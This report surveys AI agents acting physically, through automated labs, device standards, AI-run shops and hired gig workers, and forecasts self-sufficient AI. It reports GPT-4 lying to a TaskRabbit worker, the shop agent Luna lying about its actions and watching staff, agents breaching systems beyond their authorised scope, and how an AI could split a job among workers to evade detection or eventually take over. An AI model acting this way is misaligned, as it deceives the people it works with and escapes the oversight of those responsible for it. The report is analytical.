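QuEra had an instrument that could measure success directly. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had a harder problem. Szymanski and colleagues described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). Researchers gave it a list of compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. For each one, the laboratory did the following:

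1. Software chose a recipe, partly from patterns in published ones.
2. Robots weighed and mixed powders and heated them in a furnace.
3. An X-ray instrument measured the product. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged.
4. Software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target. If too little of the product matched, it chose another recipe.

The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the software's analysis unreliable and argued that about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in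 the known compounds some elements share positions at random. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that an experienced person would analyse the patterns better. The critics have the stronger case on the chemistry, but they didn't dispute that the robots had mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days. The physical work went well, and the weak point was identifying what the laboratory had made.

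A biology experiment in early 2026 avoided that weakness. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein with the extracted contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the laboratory made and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for another round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram.

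The protein glows, so an instrument could measure the yield by its light, and the software was unlikely to mistake a poor result for a good one. Another program checked beforehand that the laboratory could carry out each design. OpenAI says people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures. The companies tested one protein in one system, so nobody knows how well the cheaper mixture works for proteins that a drug company would want.

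### Help that nobody counts

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the machine or the model and choose which sites to write about. Anthropic published accounts from about six pilots and disclosed Genentech's trouble with foam, but a laboratory that tried MHS and gave up probably wouldn't appear in an announcement.

The more common omission is a count of interventions. Suppose a robot loads 72 parts an hour and needs a person once in every 200 parts. Its success rate is 99.5%, but someone has to help it about every 2.8 hours. Whether it can work a night shift alone depends on the time between interventions, but companies usually publish something like the success rate. That rate also doesn't show how long a person takes to fix each problem, which may be two seconds or half a shift.

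With that caution, results from daily use are closer to those from the controlled experiments than one would expect from the headline numbers. Figure's robot did well at one task in a prepared area but scored 56% in unfamiliar homes. Performance dropped similarly in the experiments whenever the task or the room was new. The foam problem at Genentech resembles the case of the household robot that planned routes through walls. In both cases, the controls worked but the model got the situation wrong.

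QuEra's result seems to conflict with Jia's pyramid test, in which a frozen program usually failed on the real arm. The results probably differ because far fewer unexpected things can happen on a laser bench than on a table of loose blocks. Claude also developed its program on the real laser, where it could make thousands of failed attempts because each took only a few seconds and broke nothing. On most machinery, failed attempts take longer or are more likely to cause damage.

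### Do common standards tighten control or loosen it?

A standard like MHS has two effects on human control, and they pull in opposite directions.

A standard can tighten control by enforcing limits in one place. QuEra says that MHS applies each device's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. An interlock prevents an action while some condition holds, such as moving an arm into a machine while its lid is shut. In Carnegie Mellon's safety test, researchers created six faults, and MHS blocked all six before any hardware moved. Without a standard, each laboratory writes its own connecting software, often in a hurry, and that software may have no limits.

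These limits depend on what people declare. If a user forgets to mention that a container cracks above 80 °C, the driver won't enforce that limit. The limits also apply to each device separately, so a liquid handler can stay within its permitted volumes while mixing two chemicals that should never be combined. An interlock could prevent that mixture if someone had thought of it, but nobody can list every dangerous mixture in advance.

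The same standard lets AI reach more devices because it reduces the work of connecting them. Linking n devices directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while connecting each to a common interface takes n. For 20 devices, that is 190 links compared with 20. MHS also works with any language model, including open-source ones, so a device connected for Claude can be used just as readily by a model whose developer does no monitoring.

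The work of connecting AI systems to machines has acted as an unintended safeguard. Someone who spends three weeks connecting an AI system to a chemical reactor has time to wonder whether it's a good idea, and colleagues have time to ask about it. This protection was weak and mostly slowed honest users, since a patient attacker could write the same software. Still, if connecting a machine takes an afternoon, people will connect far more of them, including many that nobody has thought about carefully.

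Which effect is larger depends mostly on who can change the limits. If an agent can edit an MHS driver's notes or replace the driver, as Claude Opus 5.5 could relax its circuit printer's limit, the limits prevent only mistakes. If changing them takes a key or switch that the agent can't operate, they also stop an agent that tries to remove them. Digital Trends reported at the launch that Anthropic had published neither the full specification nor rules for governing the standard, so outsiders couldn't check which kind of limit MHS provides. Anthropic plans further safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard open source. After that, anyone could check how the limits work or write a driver without them.

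## Recorded cases of sabotaged machinery and hired people

The limits in a machine's software protect its owner only while nobody else can change what the machine does. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran took out of service and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) noted that this centrifuge model often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and thought that a program called Stuxnet could have been the cause.

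### Machines that worked against their owners

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). It interfered with the equipment that ran the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Langner's *Stuxnet analysis*, by a German team that took the program apart, concludes that it had one specific target, Iran's nuclear programme. The worm reached many thousands of computers elsewhere but did not interfere with the machinery connected to them. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

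Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant without any new machinery. It used controls that the plant already had and needed in order to enrich uranium. Nobody who built or ran the plant wanted this to happen, so the case shows that the people who build an interface don't always decide what it does.

The Stuxnet attack on Natanz tells us little about AI because people decided what would happen there, though not the people who owned the plant. The worm's creators chose the target and wrote the instructions in advance. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm had to carry out their plan without further guidance. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and probably years of work and a government's resources.

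In December 2015, attackers broke into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Engineers restored the supply within hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand, which was possible because the switches still had handles and the engineers knew how to use them. A grid with fewer staff and no manual controls would have taken longer to recover.

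People were behind both attacks. No well-documented case shows an AI system sabotaging machinery on its own initiative, although in 2026 AI agents did exceed their authorised scope. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the computer systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Public accounts of these incidents report no physical effects. Damage on the scale of a wrecked turbine would be hard to hide, so it probably hasn't happened, but a company could easily conceal a smaller failure.

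AI systems have damaged equipment by accident, as Astra did in Zhang's robot tests, but that isn't sabotage. Even an accurate count of zero cases would mean little without the number of opportunities. Suppose 1,000 agents each had one independent chance to sabotage a machine and none did. The true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, by the method used in *ManipScope*. Nobody knows the real number of opportunities, because companies don't publish how many of their agents can reach industrial equipment.

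### From one gig worker to a marketplace

An AI system that can't use a suitable machine can ask a person instead. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test it. In one test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

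The TaskRabbit case was less impressive than many retellings suggest. A researcher operated the browser for GPT-4 and had directed it to TaskRabbit, and the worker only had to look at a picture and type. But GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, and the worker did the task despite having guessed the truth.

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for that purpose. An agent can search profiles, post a task and pay for it entirely through software. The site's homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't show how many tasks have been completed.

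Independent counts suggest that the site has far more workers than work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on one day about two weeks after the site launched. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, but the 303 listings had places for only 12,049, about one for every 45 workers. The study's figures for filled places contradict one another, but one table puts the share of places filled at 0.8%. Posters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no recorded worker.

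About a third of the listings (99) came in through channels meant for software rather than through the website. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests that a program was posting them, though a person may have told it to. Another listing from a software channel asked for someone to deliver an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." It attracted 31 applications, but the study doesn't report that anyone designed or built the shell.

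More than nine in ten of these early tasks could be done remotely. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 later listings from 31 May and judged from the requested work that 378 (48.5%) required physical action. Only 72 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and 54 of those involved physical action. They came from 20 displayed names.

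The labels are also unreliable. In the February data, 300 of the 303 listings carried the label "human", including every one posted through a software channel. YeckehZaare recorded what the listings asked for but not whether anyone did the work, and employers had already cancelled more than half of the listings. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

Reporters who tried the service had similar results. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of WIRED spent two days looking for work on RentAHuman. At first no agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour. When he applied for jobs himself, one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. heise online's *Rent a human* found that people as well as agents write the requests, and that some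 are nonsense, probably posted to add to the hype.

So there is good evidence that programs post physical tasks for people, but little evidence that people complete them. The typical listing in February drew 29 applications, so a lack of willing workers doesn't seem to be the reason. An agent with money and a real task would probably have found somebody to do it.

### Shops with an AI manager

The shops run by AI models are better evidence, because people have certainly done physical work in them at a model's direction. Anthropic opened the first, a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom, with Andon Labs, the firm that tested the butter-delivering robot. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shopkeeper, a version of Claude called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.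 Anthropic concluded in this first report that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

A second phase used better models and tools. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop became profitable, but Claudius still ran into legal trouble and people could still manipulate it.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco. Its manager, Luna, was an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 to set up the business. Luna also had a company card, a phone number, an e-mail account and access to the shop's security cameras, as Ryan reported for RetailWire. It chose what to sell, set the prices and hired two full-time workers to handle the goods. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people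 by phone and made offers, all by itself.

Many of the mistakes came from not understanding the physical situation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs on Mona, the agent that managed the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame. Luna similarly ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

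These errors resemble the one at Genentech, where Claude treated foaming samples as a software fault. But in the café, the staff were in the room and could see the problem. An AI's mistakes are much easier to catch when it instructs a person than when it controls a pipette, because a person can refuse a bad instruction and explain why.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about its actions, watched its workers and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna dismissed a worker only after being reminded of its own rules.

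The same article describes two customers who came to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could physically have taken their money, but nobody had authorised the staff to accept cash or cards, so the sale depended on the AI. The customers then exchanged e-mails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

People still had overall control, however. Fortune reports that the two workers in San Francisco were legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, whatever Luna decided. The company set up the experiment and could end it, and it had good reason to solve problems that would have stopped an AI acting in secret. The shops therefore show that people will take instructions from an AI manager backed by a real company, but not how many would do so without that backing.

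### Persuading people to give money away

Luna's staff worked for wages, but an AI that needed an unpaid favour, or help from somebody with doubts, would have to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive AI is. The preprint, first released in June 2026, is by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions.

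In the experiments on political opinions, AI models changed people's minds more than every group of humans they competed against, including champion debaters. The debaters had prepared and could win £1,000, but the AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement.

In the fourth experiment, participants exchanged text messages with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, an increase slightly more than three times as large.

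This weakens Lee's argument that an AI would find persuasion hard because people respond best to someone they trust and can meet. The AI and the fundraisers were both strangers who couldn't meet anybody, yet the AI did better. But professional fundraisers often work face to face, so the format took away their usual advantage.

The AI's advantage in the opinion experiments seems to have come mainly from how much information it provided. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI giving instructions by phone to someone up a ladder would lose much of that advantage.

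Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a long way from doing physical work for a machine:

- The participants had signed up for a paid study and had the money only because of it, so they risked nothing of their own.
- A donation takes a few seconds, whereas an errand can take an afternoon, and a longer job gives the worker time to think again.
- Save the Children is a well-known charity, so people had no reason to suspect the request.
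- Someone who does physical work may have to explain it to a neighbour, a shopkeeper or the police.

When the researchers offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect from the AI or from the fundraisers. An AI that needed somebody's help for months would have to keep persuading them or pay them, and payment seems simpler for most physical tasks. The experiment is more relevant to cases where a paid worker hesitates, as Rogers did over the flowers, but nobody has tested whether an AI can talk a reluctant worker into finishing a suspicious job.

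### Would the workers notice?

Unlike motors, people can refuse an order, notice that something is wrong and tell others. Elkus and Lee both rely on this point, and what happened in the shops partly supports them. Mona's baristas questioned its orders and mocked it publicly, and Anthropic's employees exploited Claudius more than it exploited them.

People usually reply that an AI could divide a job into small tasks so that no worker learns its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that RentAHuman's workers see only a task's description, not its aim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could already commit physical crimes through people hired in this way.

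Human organisers have recruited people without telling them the real purpose of the work. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and both said they had thought they were taking part in a television prank. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, many of them on enriching uranium, and most learned what the work was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But Oak Ridge had fences, guards and a government that could punish anyone who talked, and an employer with none of these would find it much harder to keep a project of that size secret.

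Splitting a job also has a cost, because it requires more workers, any of whom might report it. If each of n workers independently reports the job with probability q, then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose five people could do the job, and each would see enough to have a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If an AI divides the same job among 50 people, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 61% if each has a 1% chance of doing so, but falls to about 22% if each has a 3% chance. Using ten times as many people therefore improves secrecy only if each person's chance of reporting the job drops below about 2.2%, roughly a ninth of the original 20%.

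That may be easy for a job made up of ordinary errands, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. It is harder if someone has to assemble the pieces, because that person sees more than the others. Workers can also compare notes, which makes discovery more likely than the formula implies. But a report achieves nothing unless someone acts on it, and a worker who suspects a scam may drop the job without telling anyone.

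The known cases can't be used to estimate q. A striking mistake, such as an agent ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove, is more likely to be reported than an errand that nobody questions, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often people catch an AI's mistakes. They could also exaggerate how often AI hires people, since a few strange listings drew reporters from several countries. To estimate either rate, researchers would need a count of all attempts, including the unremarkable ones. RentAHuman's listings come closest to such a count, but they don't cover what happens once the work begins. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers would have to repeat the measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalising from them.

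A marketplace can notice a divided job more easily than its workers can, because it sees every task that an employer posts. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for suspicious listings, such as requests to create accounts for someone else. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A careful employer could also reword a request to avoid the rules, and rules that check each listing separately would miss a job whose parts all look harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends filters that check combinations of tasks, but these would also fail if an agent posted half of the tasks on another site.

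## Forecasts of when AI could do without human labour

An AI system that hires people depends on them and on millions of others it never deals with, such as the crews who keep the power on. In a post from early 2026, Cotra asked when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and the machinery behind them could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

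Cotra chose this milestone because people keep arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has arrived, and phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean different things to different readers. A world without people is easier to picture. The AI systems would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips to keep running. To expand, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them.

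Cotra considers it a late milestone, because machines would already have to be doing all of these jobs without help. If an AI could run a power station but people still ran it, and those people died, the AI might not have the robots it needed. She doubts that this gap between what AI could do and what it was doing would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work.

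An AI that needed human labour would have a reason not to kill everyone, but Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while humans still did some of the physical work.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In his debate with her, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

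Lee has spent years writing about robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and that companies will automate physical work at the same time.

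Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is their software, in which case better software could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially the hands. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

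One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its AI or its hardware is to let a person control it. As Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. In the butter-delivery test, people did far better than the language models when both used the same commands. This evidence favours Cotra's view. But a surgical robot has instruments designed for surgery, so it doesn't show that anyone has built a good general-purpose hand.

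### What a hand can feel

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the best-known case against today's humanoid robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to take over people's manual work within decades.

He argues that programs that recognise speech, label images or write text succeeded by learning from huge amounts of data, which engineers had first put into a suitable form. For speech, they could use earlier work by telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch, and there is no established way to record, store or play it back. The robot makers Figure and Tesla were relying on videos of people at work, which don't record touch.

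A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long.

The woman did still light the match, and a robot that was four times slower than a person would get slightly more done if it worked 168 hours a week instead of 40. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, because he thinks robots won't learn such tasks at all with current methods. The videos don't show whether he is right, since the woman had learned to light matches while she could still feel them.

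Other readers suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors could make up for the lack of touch, much as lidar helps self-driving cars. Brooks answered that he had nothing against those solutions and was only saying that ordinary video isn't enough. His claim is therefore narrower than his title suggests. He expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they will have wheels and many will have two-fingered grippers.

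Binder's article, published almost a year later, contains a different answer. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have just two rigid fingers, and in a workplace designed for robots, tools could be attached directly to the robots' arms. This answer is convincing for new factories, but less convincing for a crawl space under an old house. Also, though the hooks have no sense of touch, their users can feel some of the force through the cable that works them.

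Manufacturers are also adding touch sensors. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) describes a hand from AgiLink, an offshoot of the Chinese company AgiBot, as the first in the industry with touch sensing over its whole surface. AgiLink has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. Sensors like these could help collect the data Brooks says is missing, but someone still has to show that robots can learn from it.

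### Repairs and unwritten knowledge

Lee's other worry about robot bodies is upkeep. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. If the robot lasted only a week, its purchase price alone would come to about $179 per hour of work. Repairing it might cost much less than replacing it, but the economic case still depends on how long the parts last.

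Cotra suggested that if the production of good enough robots were visibly doubling every year, we should extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts growing quickly, but he thinks reliability is harder to forecast. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and predicting how long the remaining cases would take proved very hard.

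Robots would also need to know how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. The workers have a great deal of tacit knowledge, meaning skills and facts nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

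Cotra replied that automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems on the workers' knowledge while the workers were still around. Cotra also argued that a capable enough AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first, then improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that automating the jobs would be profitable, because plants have probably automated most routine tasks already and replacing the remaining staff might not make the plants run much faster. Cotra answered that AI companies need many more chip plants, and that automation could help to build and run them.

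The laboratory pilots give some support to both. Claude misread the foam at Genentech, but at QuEra it made thousands of quick adjustments and so removed a source of noise that a specialist had missed. Learning by trial and error would be much slower in a chip plant, where a wafer can take months to pass through.

### How many people AI needs

Long before AI could do without people entirely, it might need only a limited number of them. If the AI directed them through cameras and earpieces, they could do the manual work without expert knowledge.

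Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the physical work and leave the rest to a few thousand humans. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of each job is scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile where robots can do every task but one would still need someone on site.

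Suppose 10 million people work at 200,000 sites, and robots come to do 99% of the work at each. The remaining work would amount to 100,000 full-time jobs. But if every site needs one person present day and night, that takes about four people per site, or 800,000 in total, and they would be idle most of the time. That number would fall if the sites could wait for a travelling crew, or if engineers redesigned the remaining task so that a machine could do it.

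Binder is less concerned about leftover tasks. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That is a reasonable argument about growth, provided the workers can move to where the tasks are, but the larger economy would still stop if the people disappeared.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three stages in a sector's independence from human labour. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep producing something without any humans, however slowly. No major sector has reached this point yet. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but without people there would still be no harvest. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

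Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, but nobody has published a count. A study would have to record what people do at the mines, power stations, chip plants and their suppliers, because employment figures don't separate the workers the AI needs from those it could do without. The researchers would also have to decide where the AI's supply chain ends and how long the AI must keep running, since a data centre might run unattended for days but not for ten years.

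The number of people AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. Cotra points out that if AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

### Counting to 100 million robots

In the debate, Cotra used 10,000 humanoid robots a year as a rough figure for current production. If output doubles every year, then after n years

total = 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

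The total reaches 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures for a large robot workforce, after about 13 years. If output triples every year, the total after n years is 10,000 × (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which reaches 100 million after about nine years.

The starting figure is already out of date. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expected shipments of over 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

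The firm Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That is growth of about 70% a year.

| Robots in the first year | Growth in yearly output | Years to 100 million in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doubles | 13 |
| 10,000 | triples | 9 |
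| 50,000 | doubles | 11 |
| 50,000 | triples | 8 |
| 60,000 | grows by 70% | 13 |

Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots, Counterpoint over 22,000, and the research firm IDC nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, as 廖 (2026) reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Companies also disagree about whether a robot on wheels counts as a humanoid. These differences matter much less than how long the growth continues, because with yearly doubling, starting with twice as many robots brings the date forward by only one year.

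The same arithmetic shows how much wear would matter. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, yearly doubling gives an output of about 51 million in 2036. If each robot lasted only a week, maintaining a fleet of 100 million would take

100 million × 52 = 5.2 billion robots a year,

or about a hundred times that output. This would take almost seven more doublings, until 2043. If each robot lasted a year, one more doubling would be enough.

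Poor durability would delay a robot workforce by years rather than decades if production kept doubling. But production probably wouldn't keep doubling, because hardly anyone would buy a robot that wears out in a week. An output of 5.2 billion robots a year would also be more than 50 times the world's annual production of motor vehicles.

### When robots build the robots

Production could grow faster if robots also made the robots and factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

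Binder arrived at a similar figure for robot factories using official statistics. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 record what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder treated robots and computer chips as goods that the economy makes for itself, and applied a method of von Neumann's for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In a simplified economy with only one product,

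growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output ÷ value of machines and buildings,

where output excludes whatever the economy uses up in production. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested everything could double its output roughly every year. If it reinvested half, doubling would take 20 months.

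Growth would be slower at first because there are few robots today and too few machine tools to build them faster. Binder estimates that the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years. Even so, he expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years, much sooner than Lee does.

Both analyses estimate how fast production could grow once AI can do people's cognitive work, but they don't estimate when AI will be able to. Binder says nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050. He also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate robots, and that robot hardware isn't the bottleneck. If Lee and Brooks are right about hands and repairs, rapid growth would have to wait until engineers solved those problems.

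### Asking experts and chatbots

Surveys give a wide range of dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

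The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys are subject to such framing effects and may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would build, so even a perfect answer wouldn't give a date for self-sufficient AI.

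*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. It defined this as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than carrying out all of them.

For *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive by itself, such as self-repair and a lasting energy supply, and had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, instead of experts, rate the difficulty of each. He concluded that AI would probably take more than a century to become independent without human help. But in one of the five runs, the model rated the technologies as easier when people gave less help, the opposite of the other four runs. Yamakawa warns against putting much trust in these predictions.

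### Earlier forecasts and the next few years

Forecasts about robots have often been too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but even Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in early 2026. Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with, but by 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads.

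More recently, Counterpoint predicted that the total number of humanoids installed would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's robots. The total is on course, but in the first half of 2026 manufacturing took only 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Entertainment took about a third, and research and data collection took 27%.

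Brooks also predicts that humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity won't be used profitably until after September 2035.

Before then, Cotra and Lee would both track the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra would also track improvements in robot hands, and would forecast a later date if general-purpose robot control made no progress for a couple of years. Lee would also look at cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

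Cotra and Lee disagree about whether specialised machines would be evidence that AI could do without human labour. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a job in the AI supply chain. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. So only robots that can step into a person's place would convince him that the last 1% was disappearing.

The number of humanoid robots roughly tripled in 2026, which is evidence for Cotra's view. But Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve or guide visitors in places like theme parks and shops. It says factories and warehouses are still mostly running trials, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.
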